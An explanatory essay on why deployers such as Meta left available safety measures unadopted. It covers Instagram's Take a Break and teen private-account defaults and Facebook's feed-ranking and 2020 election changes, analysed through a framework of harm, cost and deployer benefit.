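# AI safety measures that were available but not adopted

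## How to tell whether technique, cost or demand stood in the way

Organisations that run AI systems sometimes let a harm continue even though someone, often one of their own employees, has found a way to reduce it. A *deployer* is whoever decides how a system runs in practice, such as a social network, an AI laboratory or a police force. A *measure* is a change to the system, its settings or the rules for its use that should reduce a harm. A deployer may go without a measure because nobody knows how to make one work, because it costs more than it is worth, or because nobody the deployer has to heed wants it badly enough. The reason matters because research funding can produce a better technique but does not by itself give a company a reason to use it.

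In December 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder that suggests teenagers stop after they have been scrolling for a while. It was off by default at first, and hardly anyone switched it on. About two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up features of this kind, according to testimony in The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. The team behind the reminder argued for turning it on by default for younger teenagers. George Volichenko, a data scientist on the team, told a federal jury in August 2026 that this was never approved because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." Those metrics measure how long and how often people use the products of Meta, Instagram's owner, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Instagram changed the default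 in September 2024, almost three years after the reminder launched.

### Four conditions

A measure that was not adopted counts as available if it existed at the time, there was evidence that it worked, the deployer could afford it, and the people making the decision knew about it.

A measure counts as existing if the deployer could have used it at the time, which excludes prototypes that matured later. The evidence that it worked can fall short of proof, such as a trial or another deployer's experience. The Instagram case is weaker on evidence than it looks, because low uptake shows that few teenagers saw the reminder but not how much it would have helped the rest. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Arturo Bejar, a former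 Meta engineer who appeared for the states suing the company, blamed the opt-in setting but also how easily teenagers could snooze the reminder, which they could still do if it were on by default.

A measure was affordable if the deployer could have paid for it and carried on operating, whether or not it was worth the price. Meta could pay for a reminder, but a few volunteers who release an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) may be unable to pay for round-the-clock human review.

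Knowledge is harder to establish, because people in an organisation can know something that its chief does not. Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, said in court that the company knew fewer people would use the reminder if it was not the default. But the states' lawyer also produced messages in which designers preparing a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content mentioned advice from Meta's lawyers to restrict the data Mosseri would see, so as to limit his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he was not aware of the exchange. If staff do keep figures from an executive, he can honestly say he did not know them, but the organisation still knew, and the organisation decides whether to adopt the measure.

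### Harm, cost and benefit

The remaining cases can be sorted by three quantities. H is the harm a measure would prevent minus any harm it causes, such as when a filter deletes lawful posts. C is the measure's cost to the deployer in money, staff time, lost use or lost performance, which alignment researchers call the safety tax. B is the benefit to the deployer of adopting the measure, such as fewer lawsuits, more customers, better staff retention or less intervention from regulators. All three must be expressed in the same unit, usually money, and the deployer has to forecast them when deciding whether to adopt the measure.

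The deployer adopts when B is at least C. H does not appear in that rule, because the people who suffer the harm are mostly not the people who decide. It comes in when one asks what went wrong:

- The technique constraint binds when no known measure gives a useful H.
- The cost constraint binds when a measure works but C is greater than H.
- The demand constraint binds when B is less than C, and C is less than H.

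*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes measures that AI companies use against weapons-related misuse of their most capable models. Targeted unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, is a plausible example of trouble with technique. A little further training on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back, which leaves H small. Data filtering, which removes dangerous text before training, is a plausible example of trouble with cost. It can reduce some risks, but a filter that caught everything an attacker might use would also remove much of the biology and computer security that doctors and defenders need. With a filter that strict, C could well exceed H.

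An example with invented numbers shows how demand can stand in the way. Suppose H is 10, C is 4 and B is 1. The measure would leave society as a whole 6 better off but the deployer 3 worse off, so the deployer doesn't adopt it. The table shows what happens when C or B changes and H stays at 10.

| Change | C | B | Does the deployer adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | No |
| Researchers halve the cost | 2 | 1 | No |
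| Researchers cut the cost by four fifths | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |
| A new law makes it expensive to go without | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| The cost halves and the benefit doubles | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The obstacle is labelled demand because, at a cost of 4, the measure was already worth buying for everyone taken together. Technical research could still get it adopted by making it so cheap that even a deployer with almost no reason to care would take it. In the example, that requires cutting the cost by at least three quarters, which is demanding, and halving it is not enough. The last row is more hopeful, because halving the cost and doubling the benefit are enough together, though neither is enough alone.

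Many measures also come in a weak and a strong version, and the weak one can leave little demand for the strong one. Suppose an opt-in version of the invented measure costs nothing, prevents almost no harm, and already earns the deployer 0.9 in good publicity and legal cover. The strong version then adds only 0.1 to B, so its cost would have to fall to 0.1 before the deployer adopted it. Something like this may have happened at Instagram. Volichenko testified that when he raised the low uptake, he was told not to worry, since the team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits. If so, the opt-in reminder was already giving the company part of what it wanted.

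The dispute is nearly always over H. Deployers can often measure C directly with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a changed version of a product and compares them with the rest. C can also be a guess, though, and Volichenko described fear at Instagram of a large drop in the metrics. Harm is harder to measure because it is spread over many people, has several causes, and may appear years later. The deployer also holds most of the data. Meta says its research found no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and a lack of well-being, while the states blamed its products for anxiety, depression and suicide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as open questions how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks and how far measures reduce them in real use.

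Which constraint was the obstacle depends on how much harm the measure would have prevented. Suppose the measure would have cost the company 4 units and benefited it by 1. If it would have prevented 10 units of harm, demand was the obstacle. If it would have prevented 3, the measure cost too much. If it would have prevented almost none, nobody had an effective technique. A company and its accusers can agree on every event and every dollar of cost and still classify the case differently, because they disagree about the harm prevented.

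### Measures on record

Whether a measure existed is the easiest condition to check, because several groups have compiled lists. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers had published since 2023. Only 101 are technical or security measures. Another 295 concern how a system is run, including testing, data handling and monitoring after release. Governance accounts for 248, and disclosure and accountability for 171. The remaining 16, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

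The total of 831 entries probably overstates the stock of available measures. Two documents, one from the American standards institute NIST and one from the British government, supply 373 of the entries, and a framework that divides its advice finely adds more entries than one that does not. Saeri and colleagues did not assess effectiveness or cost, and they caution that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or its rate of adoption. An entry therefore shows only that somebody had proposed the measure by a certain date, and it leaves H, C and B blank.

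*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so competitors had already promised a little under half of what the median company lacked. The gap between the median and the best available score was widest in governance, such as board committees and internal audit (20% against 75%), and narrowest in risk analysis (17% against 39%). Stelling and colleagues tentatively suggest that governance has an adoption problem, since banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had such arrangements for decades, whereas risk analysis may have an innovation problem, because mature methods may not exist yet.

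One company's commitment is some evidence that others could make it too, but it is weaker evidence than a measure in operation. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, and that those further from the frontier may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. It calls the science on child safety and image-based abuse "comparatively mature" and says the binding constraint is standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that users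 cannot easily remove. That list includes both technical and non-technical obstacles, and which kind applies can depend on the deployer, even for the same harm. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block abusive requests today, so technique is unlikely to be what stops it. For an open-weight model, building a safeguard that survives retraining by outsiders is still a research problem.

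### Where the evidence comes from

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a deployer knew, because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. But the public mostly sees the ones that an opposing lawyer has picked. Mosseri complained in court of "lawyers taking small bits from much larger documents", and the figures on use of the break reminder show that he had a point. Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenagers switched the reminder on and then took the break, a later review put the figure at 0.2%, and an internal document that the states introduced put use at 1.8% at one time. The highest figure is eleven times the lowest, partly because they do not all count the same thing. The choice of figure hardly matters here, since all of them are tiny, but it could decide a closer question.

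Companies also select which documents to disclose. According to The Next Web, Volichenko testified that Instagram staff routinely marked documents as confidential legal communications if their release would have been unwelcome to the company. This is one former employee's account, but if it is right, both sides have filtered the documents that reach a courtroom. Testimony can also mislead when only part of it is reported. Fogu acknowledged that a slide in a 2023 presentation no longer included a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, suicide, hate, nudity and violent content as adults did, but under questioning by Meta's lawyer he added that the figure was on a different slide.

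Sworn testimony is useful because the other side can question the witness. Volichenko testified under subpoena and without pay, but he had left Meta because he felt it did not share his values. When questioned by Meta's lawyer, he agreed that two in a thousand still amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. Asked whether the company's announcement about the tool had been a sham, he said it was accurate and that the goal had been too modest. Answers like these deserve extra weight because they hurt the side that called the witness. The same goes for Mosseri's admission that parents had no way of knowing how few teenagers would use the feature. An employee at Volichenko's level can rarely explain the reasoning of the people above him. No court ruled on his testimony, because Meta settled with the states that same month for up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing, according to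 Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*.

Official tests, in which a public body measures a system under fixed conditions, are the evidence least influenced by either party. But they measure the system, not the deployer's use of it. A face-matching program that does well on a laboratory's passport photographs may do much worse on a police force's street footage.

Leaked documents are a biased sample because leakers copy what seems damning. Leaks also make later records sparser. Mosseri testified that after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked the "Facebook Files" in 2021, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and cut the rest of the company's access to it.

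Company statements are rarely false, but they can mislead by omission. When the reminder launched, Mosseri correctly wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set it kept it on, but he didn't mention that very few had set it. General claims to practise "risk management" are even less informative. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025), an earlier version of the catalogue of 831 measures, observed that an organisation could take almost any action on AI risk and believe, or claim, that it counted as risk management.

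### Hindsight and the cases nobody hears about

After a disaster, the one measure that would have prevented it stands out, but when the deployer was deciding, it was one of hundreds on a list, and the deployer could not know which one it would regret leaving out. The disaster also leads people to overestimate H. Suppose a measure would have removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a loss of 1,000. H was 10 when the deployer decided, so the measure was not worth buying at a cost of 40. Once the loss has happened, people compare 40 with 1,000 and conclude that the deployer was negligent.

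Looking for evidence that dates from before the harm came to light, such as a proposal, a test, an estimate or a refusal with a stated reason, helps protect against this error. The Instagram case has fairly good evidence of this kind. The proposal to change the default came while Volichenko was at the company, which he left in 2023, so the argument for it does not depend on anything that emerged at the trial three years later.

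Selection bias is harder to correct, because a measure that a deployer adopts without fuss, and that works, produces no lawsuit, leak or news story. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) drew on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found some response to the harm in 6,893 of them. The dataset is a rich record of what organisations do after something goes wrong, from withdrawing a feature to denying responsibility. Because it covers only incidents that happened, it omits those that a measure prevented.

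Looking at companies rather than incidents helps only a little. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined the public documents of the world's largest companies and found that 71 of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks, though the companies rarely said which risk it addressed. The researchers stress that the public record can mislead, because a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to protect a competitive advantage, or may describe a risk at length and do nothing about it.

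Well-documented refusals don't show how often deployers refuse. They probably also overstate how often demand was the obstacle, because a memo rejecting a safety feature to protect metrics is more useful in court and more newsworthy than a test that found no effect. They can show how a refusal comes about, and that explanation is more secure when it rests on a comparison. Two deployers may face the same choice and decide differently, or one deployer may change its mind while the technique stays the same. Instagram changed its default in 2024, after the states sued in 2023. That timing suggests that demand rose, though Meta was also launching separate accounts for teenagers in 2024, which may have lowered the cost of the change, and Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled.

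## Changes to feed ranking that were tested and then weakened or dropped

Facebook (now Meta) faced much the same choice several times, which makes its decisions better evidence about a deployer's reasons than a single refusal would be. In 2019 and 2020, its staff proposed a series of changes to how its news feed ranks posts. The company adopted some of them for a few topics or countries, approved a weakened version of another, and ran a further batch for a few weeks around an election.

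### How an engagement-ranked feed works

An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by how much activity each is likely to draw from the person looking at it. For every candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the post with the highest total first:

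score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the number of points the action earns. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. The probabilities come from data about past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights.

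In December 2017, with users commenting, liking and resharing less than before, Facebook planned to rebuild its feed for 2018 around a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the metric's point values, taken from internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) confirms that emoji reactions, including "angry", counted five times as much as likes, and dates this weighting to 2017.

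Suppose the system has to rank two posts for one user, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative political post. The example below uses invented probabilities and Facebook's point values, and leaves out the multipliers.

| Action | Points | Photo: probability | Photo: score | Provocation: probability | Provocation: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
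| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | | 1.20 |

The provocation ranks first, although the user is eight times as likely to like the photo. If Facebook halved the points for a comment to 15, the photo would score 0.85 and the provocation 0.75, so the photo would rank first. The order changes at 20 points per comment. With a high enough weight on comments, provocations rank first even if nobody at the company prefers them.

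Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice and correctly predicted that people would spend less time on the platform. But tests that August showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Publishers and politicians adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the change.

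### What Facebook's staff proposed

The 2018 formula also included a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post in the feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests on civic and health posts showed that reducing this component reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

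Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues in April 2020 after briefing Zuckerberg. He was open to a test, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, and the change gave less prominence to posts that provoke them. A version strong enough to matter would probably have lowered MSI.

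A related proposal from April 2019 was to limit deep reshares, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Social Media Today reported a study in which 38% of views of link posts with misinformation came after two reshares, as did 65% of views of photo posts with misinformation. The figure was about 20% for content from Pages, the public profiles of organisations and celebrities. Limiting reshare depth would therefore reduce views of misinformation proportionally more than views of Page content, without anyone having to decide what is true.

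Staff valued that property in countries where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its classifiers missed a lot. Facebook's undated internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes their plan for a month-long test in most of the countries that the company rated most at risk, excluding the United States. The test would limit the speed of fast-moving reshares for one group of users, demote anything at a reshare depth of two or more for another, and remove the downstream-share component for all topics from a third group's feed. The note says all three changes have "proven effects on misinformation". A colleague asked whether the data on reshare depth came only from the United States and was told that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content fall. The team planned to measure MSI and sessions (the number of times people open Facebook)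 alongside the harms.

The note describes these measures as meant for crises. Facebook may have been willing to act only where it might be blamed for a massacre. Or the drawbacks of slowing every reshare may be justified in a country close to civil war but not in a stable one like Denmark. The note doesn't report the size of the measures' effects, which one would need to know to choose between these explanations.

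The "bad for the world" test is easier to interpret. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and demoted those posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reviewed the internal summary of the results. The first version made objectionable posts less visible but reduced sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". In the second version, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

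Both versions relied on predicting the same survey answer, so Facebook already had the technique it needed for the stronger one. The summary that Roose and colleagues quote doesn't give the size of the fall in sessions, and a fall of 10% would be a much better excuse than a fall of 0.1%. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the effect on time spent was never the sole reason for a change to the feed. That is compatible with what happened, because one consideration can be decisive even when there are others.

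Two other proposals met political objections. "Correct the record" would have notified people who had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. A second tool demoted "hate bait", posts that break no rule but draw many hateful comments. People familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed the first and limited the second to groups, because both would have mainly affected right-wing publishers or the people who shared their stories. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, denied that politics or lost usage had decided either case. He said the notifications had worked less well than hoped, and that hostile users could get a page demoted by spamming it with toxic comments. The second objection is a good one, and if Rosen's account is right, technical problems were at least part of the reason both tools were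 held back.

### The 2020 election measures

Facebook prepared emergency changes, which it called "break glass" measures, for the American election of November 2020. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) puts their number at 63. One was a "virality circuit breaker" to slow the spread of misinformation. Another gave more weight to news ecosystem quality, a secret score for each publisher's journalism that normally played a minor part in ranking. Zuckerberg agreed to that change several days after the vote, when staff showed him that false claims about the count were going viral. Employees said that large mainstream outlets became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so, and some asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent".

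González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, whose co-authors include Meta employees, traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Among false posts with at least 100 reshares, the average number of reshares moved with the emergency measures:

| Period | Emergency measures | Average reshares per false post |
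|---|---|---|
| Before 9 October | Few | 770 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 |
| 10 December to 1 January | Few | 572 |
| After 1 January | Many | 534 |

A fall, a rise and another fall are better evidence that the measures worked than a single drop would be. But the number of widely shared false posts had been declining steadily since July, before the known measures began, and González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook made other changes it never documented. The academics among them asked Meta for more detail about the measures and did not get it. They also cite an outside audit that found minimal effects from the best-known measure, the change in favour of credible news sources, though the package as a whole may still have worked.

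The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Facebook rolled back many of the measures after 6 November, while González-Bailón and colleagues date a rollback to late November through mid-December. When employees asked to keep the calmer feed, it was unclear how that would affect the time people spent on Facebook. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the measures would have reduced use too much for the company to keep them. Emergency rules are often too blunt for ordinary times, so a plan to withdraw them does not by itself show that Facebook acted wrongly. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, dismissed the wider findings from the leaked papers as resting on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context."

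### What outside researchers found

Academics have since tested similar ideas without asking the platforms. For each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers also felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

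Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. So at least for politics, some of the engagement that a company loses by changing the ranking is with posts that users say they do not want. But when Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell mainly because attacks on the reader's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Placing the less hostile tweet first when users liked two tweets equally largely solved this problem, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to reorder.

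In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X (formerly Twitter). *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent the political posts to a language model. The model checked each post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

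The study lasted ten days, including a three-day baseline. The researchers moved hostile posts down the feed for some of the 727 participants and left the feed unchanged for the others. Compared with the unchanged group, people with the altered feed saw 91% fewer hostile posts and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. A parallel experiment on 529 other people makes the effect more credible, because adding hostile posts to their feeds made their feelings 2.5 degrees colder.

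The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on sessions, time spent, or the rates of likes and reposts. According to ScienceBlog, people in the published study who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports a slight drop in engagement.

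The largest test so far suggests that the downside of changing the ranking depends on the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, in an experiment that ran for six months around the 2024 American election. Some alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. Others added posts likely to interest both parties, posts that contradict political stereotypes, or news from credible outlets.

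Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between profit and social benefit. The time figures don't include what a company would have to pay to run a language model over everybody's posts.

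Only three of the ten preregistered outcomes changed, and one of those changes was that users reported slightly worse experiences. The experiment had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Analysed separately, two of the five alternatives significantly reduced polarisation. One added credible news, but it also made users' experiences worse. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, with no significant effect on experience, and is the closest of the five to what Facebook's staff had wanted to do in 2020.

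### The evidence that ranking changes few minds

Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded in 2021 that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Meta also gave outside academics unusual access for a set of experiments during the 2020 election, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. One experiment replaced engagement ranking with newest-first order. Facebook users became less likely to engage with political content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and participation did not change, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*.

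Newest-first order is a crude tool, and none of the staff proposals resembled it. A companion experiment came closer to them by removing all reshared posts from people's feeds between September and December 2020. This went much further than limiting deep reshares, yet R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that participants did not become significantly less polarised.

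In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the newest-first study had not accounted for the emergency measures. They showed that these measures systematically reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so the comparison group was not seeing Facebook's normal feed. UTS reported an estimate that the measures cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources by about 24%. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

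The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's normal ranking spread no more misinformation than a newest-first feed would have. It weakens the results on attitudes less, because those would reverse only if the missing quarter of untrustworthy content changed people's minds while the rest had almost no effect.

A further paper from the same project, published in July 2026, makes that less likely. For three months around the election, researchers removed posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed. The change to feeds was small, about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and the emergency measures affected this experiment as well. The method also covers only sources that fact-checkers had caught spreading falsehoods at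 least twice. A similar definition used by González-Bailón and colleagues covered about 16,000 of the 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false, because ordinary users had started most of those posts.

None of these experiments, by Meta's partners or by outsiders, can show what happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone. A party that posts 80% negative material because the ranking rewards it will keep doing so when a few thousand volunteers get a different feed. If most of the harm comes from what politicians and publishers choose to write, experiments on individual readers will understate it. Nobody has measured how large that effect is, so it cannot simply be counted as additional harm.

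### Demand, if the harm was real

Facebook's later conduct is the best evidence that it had lacked a reason to act more than it had lacked a method. In August 2021, sixteen months after Stepanov's memo, the company announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Nothing in the record suggests that it had found a new technique in the meantime, but critics had attacked it over the way election protesters used Facebook before the Capitol riot of January 2021, and users had said in surveys that they wanted less politics. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said the company now felt that for sensitive categories such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

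A demand constraint is therefore the most likely explanation for downstream MSI and the "bad for the world" model, and the evidence for it is moderately strong. Internal records from the time show that staff had measures that reduced exposure to the content in question, and that the company limited their use because of an engagement metric. The evidence is weakest on how much the measures would benefit society. They plainly reduced the harm if it lies in people seeing posts they consider bad for the world. But if the harm lies in changed political attitudes, the American experiments found an effect somewhere between small and zero, so the real obstacle may have been the lack of an effective technique. The case for a demand constraint is weaker still for the election measures, because their effect on use remains unknown and Facebook intended them to be temporary from the start.

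## Protective default settings for teenagers on Instagram

A change to feed ranking reaches every user, but Instagram often offered its protections for teenagers as settings, and it left many of them off by default. Between 2019 and 2024, employees repeatedly proposed turning such protections on for all teenagers. Their managers usually chose an opt-in version or made no change.

Much of the detail comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a 235-page brief by six American school districts in their lawsuit against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The districts' lawyers wrote it to convince a judge that the case should go to trial, so it gives one side's reading of the documents. Its figures deserve more trust than its characterizations, because the lawyers cite an exhibit for nearly every figure and Meta could challenge any errors.

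### What a default changes

For a measure that works account by account, the harm it prevents is roughly the number of teenagers (N), times the share who have it on (s), times the average benefit to each of them (e):

H = N × s × e

The same software will have very different uptake as an opt-in feature than as a default. The table gives the uptake of four opt-in measures on Instagram. Some of the figures come from the districts' brief, and the others come from internal documents that a group of states showed to jurors in their own case against Meta in August 2026, as reported in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

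| Opt-in measure | What it does | Uptake in the brief | Uptake shown to jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | Suggests a pause after a long session | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| Quiet Mode | Silences late-night notifications | 0.26% of Instagram users | 8.7% |
| Hidden like counts | Removes the number of likes from posts | 3.48% of young users | None given |
| Limits on strangers | Restricts their comments and messages | 0.08% of young users | None given |

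The two figures for Quiet Mode differ so much that they probably cover different groups or periods. Even the higher one means that more than nine in ten people did not use it.

By July 2019, Meta's researchers had noted that users had trouble finding the company's tools. Instagram's former head of safety and well-being testified that most users don't change their default settings until a crisis, which is too late for a setting meant to keep strangers away. After Instagram turned on a set of protections for teenagers by default in 2024, Meta said that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 kept them, according to The Next Web. That figure overstates their satisfaction with the settings, because anyone under 16 needs a parent's consent to turn them off.

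Volichenko reported that 0.2% of teenagers used the break reminder. Raising that share to 97% would multiply the number of users by 485. A default reminder would therefore prevent more harm than an opt-in one even if it helped the average user only one four-hundredth as much. The average benefit would probably fall, because the few teenagers who switch a reminder on are likely to be the keenest to use it.

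The teenagers who find a protective setting themselves may not be the ones who need it most. An unpublished study that Meta ran with the University of Chicago found that teenagers who had been through more hardship, such as bullying at school, reported paying less attention to how they used social media. It found no association between parents' supervision and how much attention teenagers paid. Both findings appear in The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a trial transcript. The findings are correlational, but they count against relying on teenagers or parents to find the right setting.

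The deployer's cost also grows with s. According to the districts' brief, Meta's analysts projected that more than 99% of teenagers would not use an opt-in break reminder, and concluded that it would have no effect on time spent or revenue. Because so few teenagers would use it, the opt-in reminder would cost Meta little but also do little to protect them.

### Private accounts

Only followers the owner has approved can see the posts on a private Instagram account, but in 2019 strangers could still message, tag and mention the account. Guy Rosen had warned Mosseri in August 2018 that "all the bad stuff happens" when someone looks up a girl on Instagram, sends her a message, and the two start talking.

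In autumn 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default and stopping strangers from tagging them, mentioning them or adding them to group messages. Meta then asked its growth team, whose job is to increase the number of users, how these changes would affect engagement, and one reply predicted that they would "likely smash" it.

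The idea returned in March 2020 under the name Smart Defaults. Researchers said Instagram could either make all new teenagers' accounts private or encourage teenagers to opt in, and noted that opting in carried less risk for engagement metrics. The growth team forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year under a true private default. In April, the well-being researchers learned there would be no new default settings.

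The districts allege that Meta's leadership then asked the researchers for a justification, "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". In their note of 3 April, the researchers argued that messages from strangers help new users form good connections, and mentioned growth only in passing. One of them complained privately that safety was supposed to be the team's whole purpose, and a colleague answered that the purpose was to prevent another article like the one *The Atlantic* published in 2018 about harassment on Instagram. These messages make the note look insincere, but its argument isn't absurd, since a 15-year-old with an unusual hobby may well want to hear from strangers who share it. According to the brief, one of the two researchers who wrote the note was promoted a month later, but the promotion proves nothing unless the reason for it is known.

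By August 2020, Meta's leaders were considering the proposal again. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it immediately. Only the growth team advised against launching for the time being, forecasting that the change would reduce daily teenage users by 2.2% after five years. Meta did not launch it, and employees later wrote that the company had dropped the plan because "the growth impact was too high".

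According to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), in 2021 the company stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they were not connected to, and announced private defaults for new users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some countries. The districts reply that new users saw a screen asking them to choose between a public and a private account, with private already selected, and that the change excluded teenagers who had already joined. According to the former head of safety, Meta's staff knew that this approach would produce fewer private accounts than a true default.

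The 2021 version also had a technical weakness. In February 2022, employees found that adults still sent half of all message requests to teenagers. The block did not cover senders who had never stated an age or whose age Meta's models could not predict, and adults could avoid it by claiming to be teenagers. Default settings for teenagers work only if Meta can identify them, and it now uses AI to find suspected teenagers who have registered as adults and applies the protections to them too.

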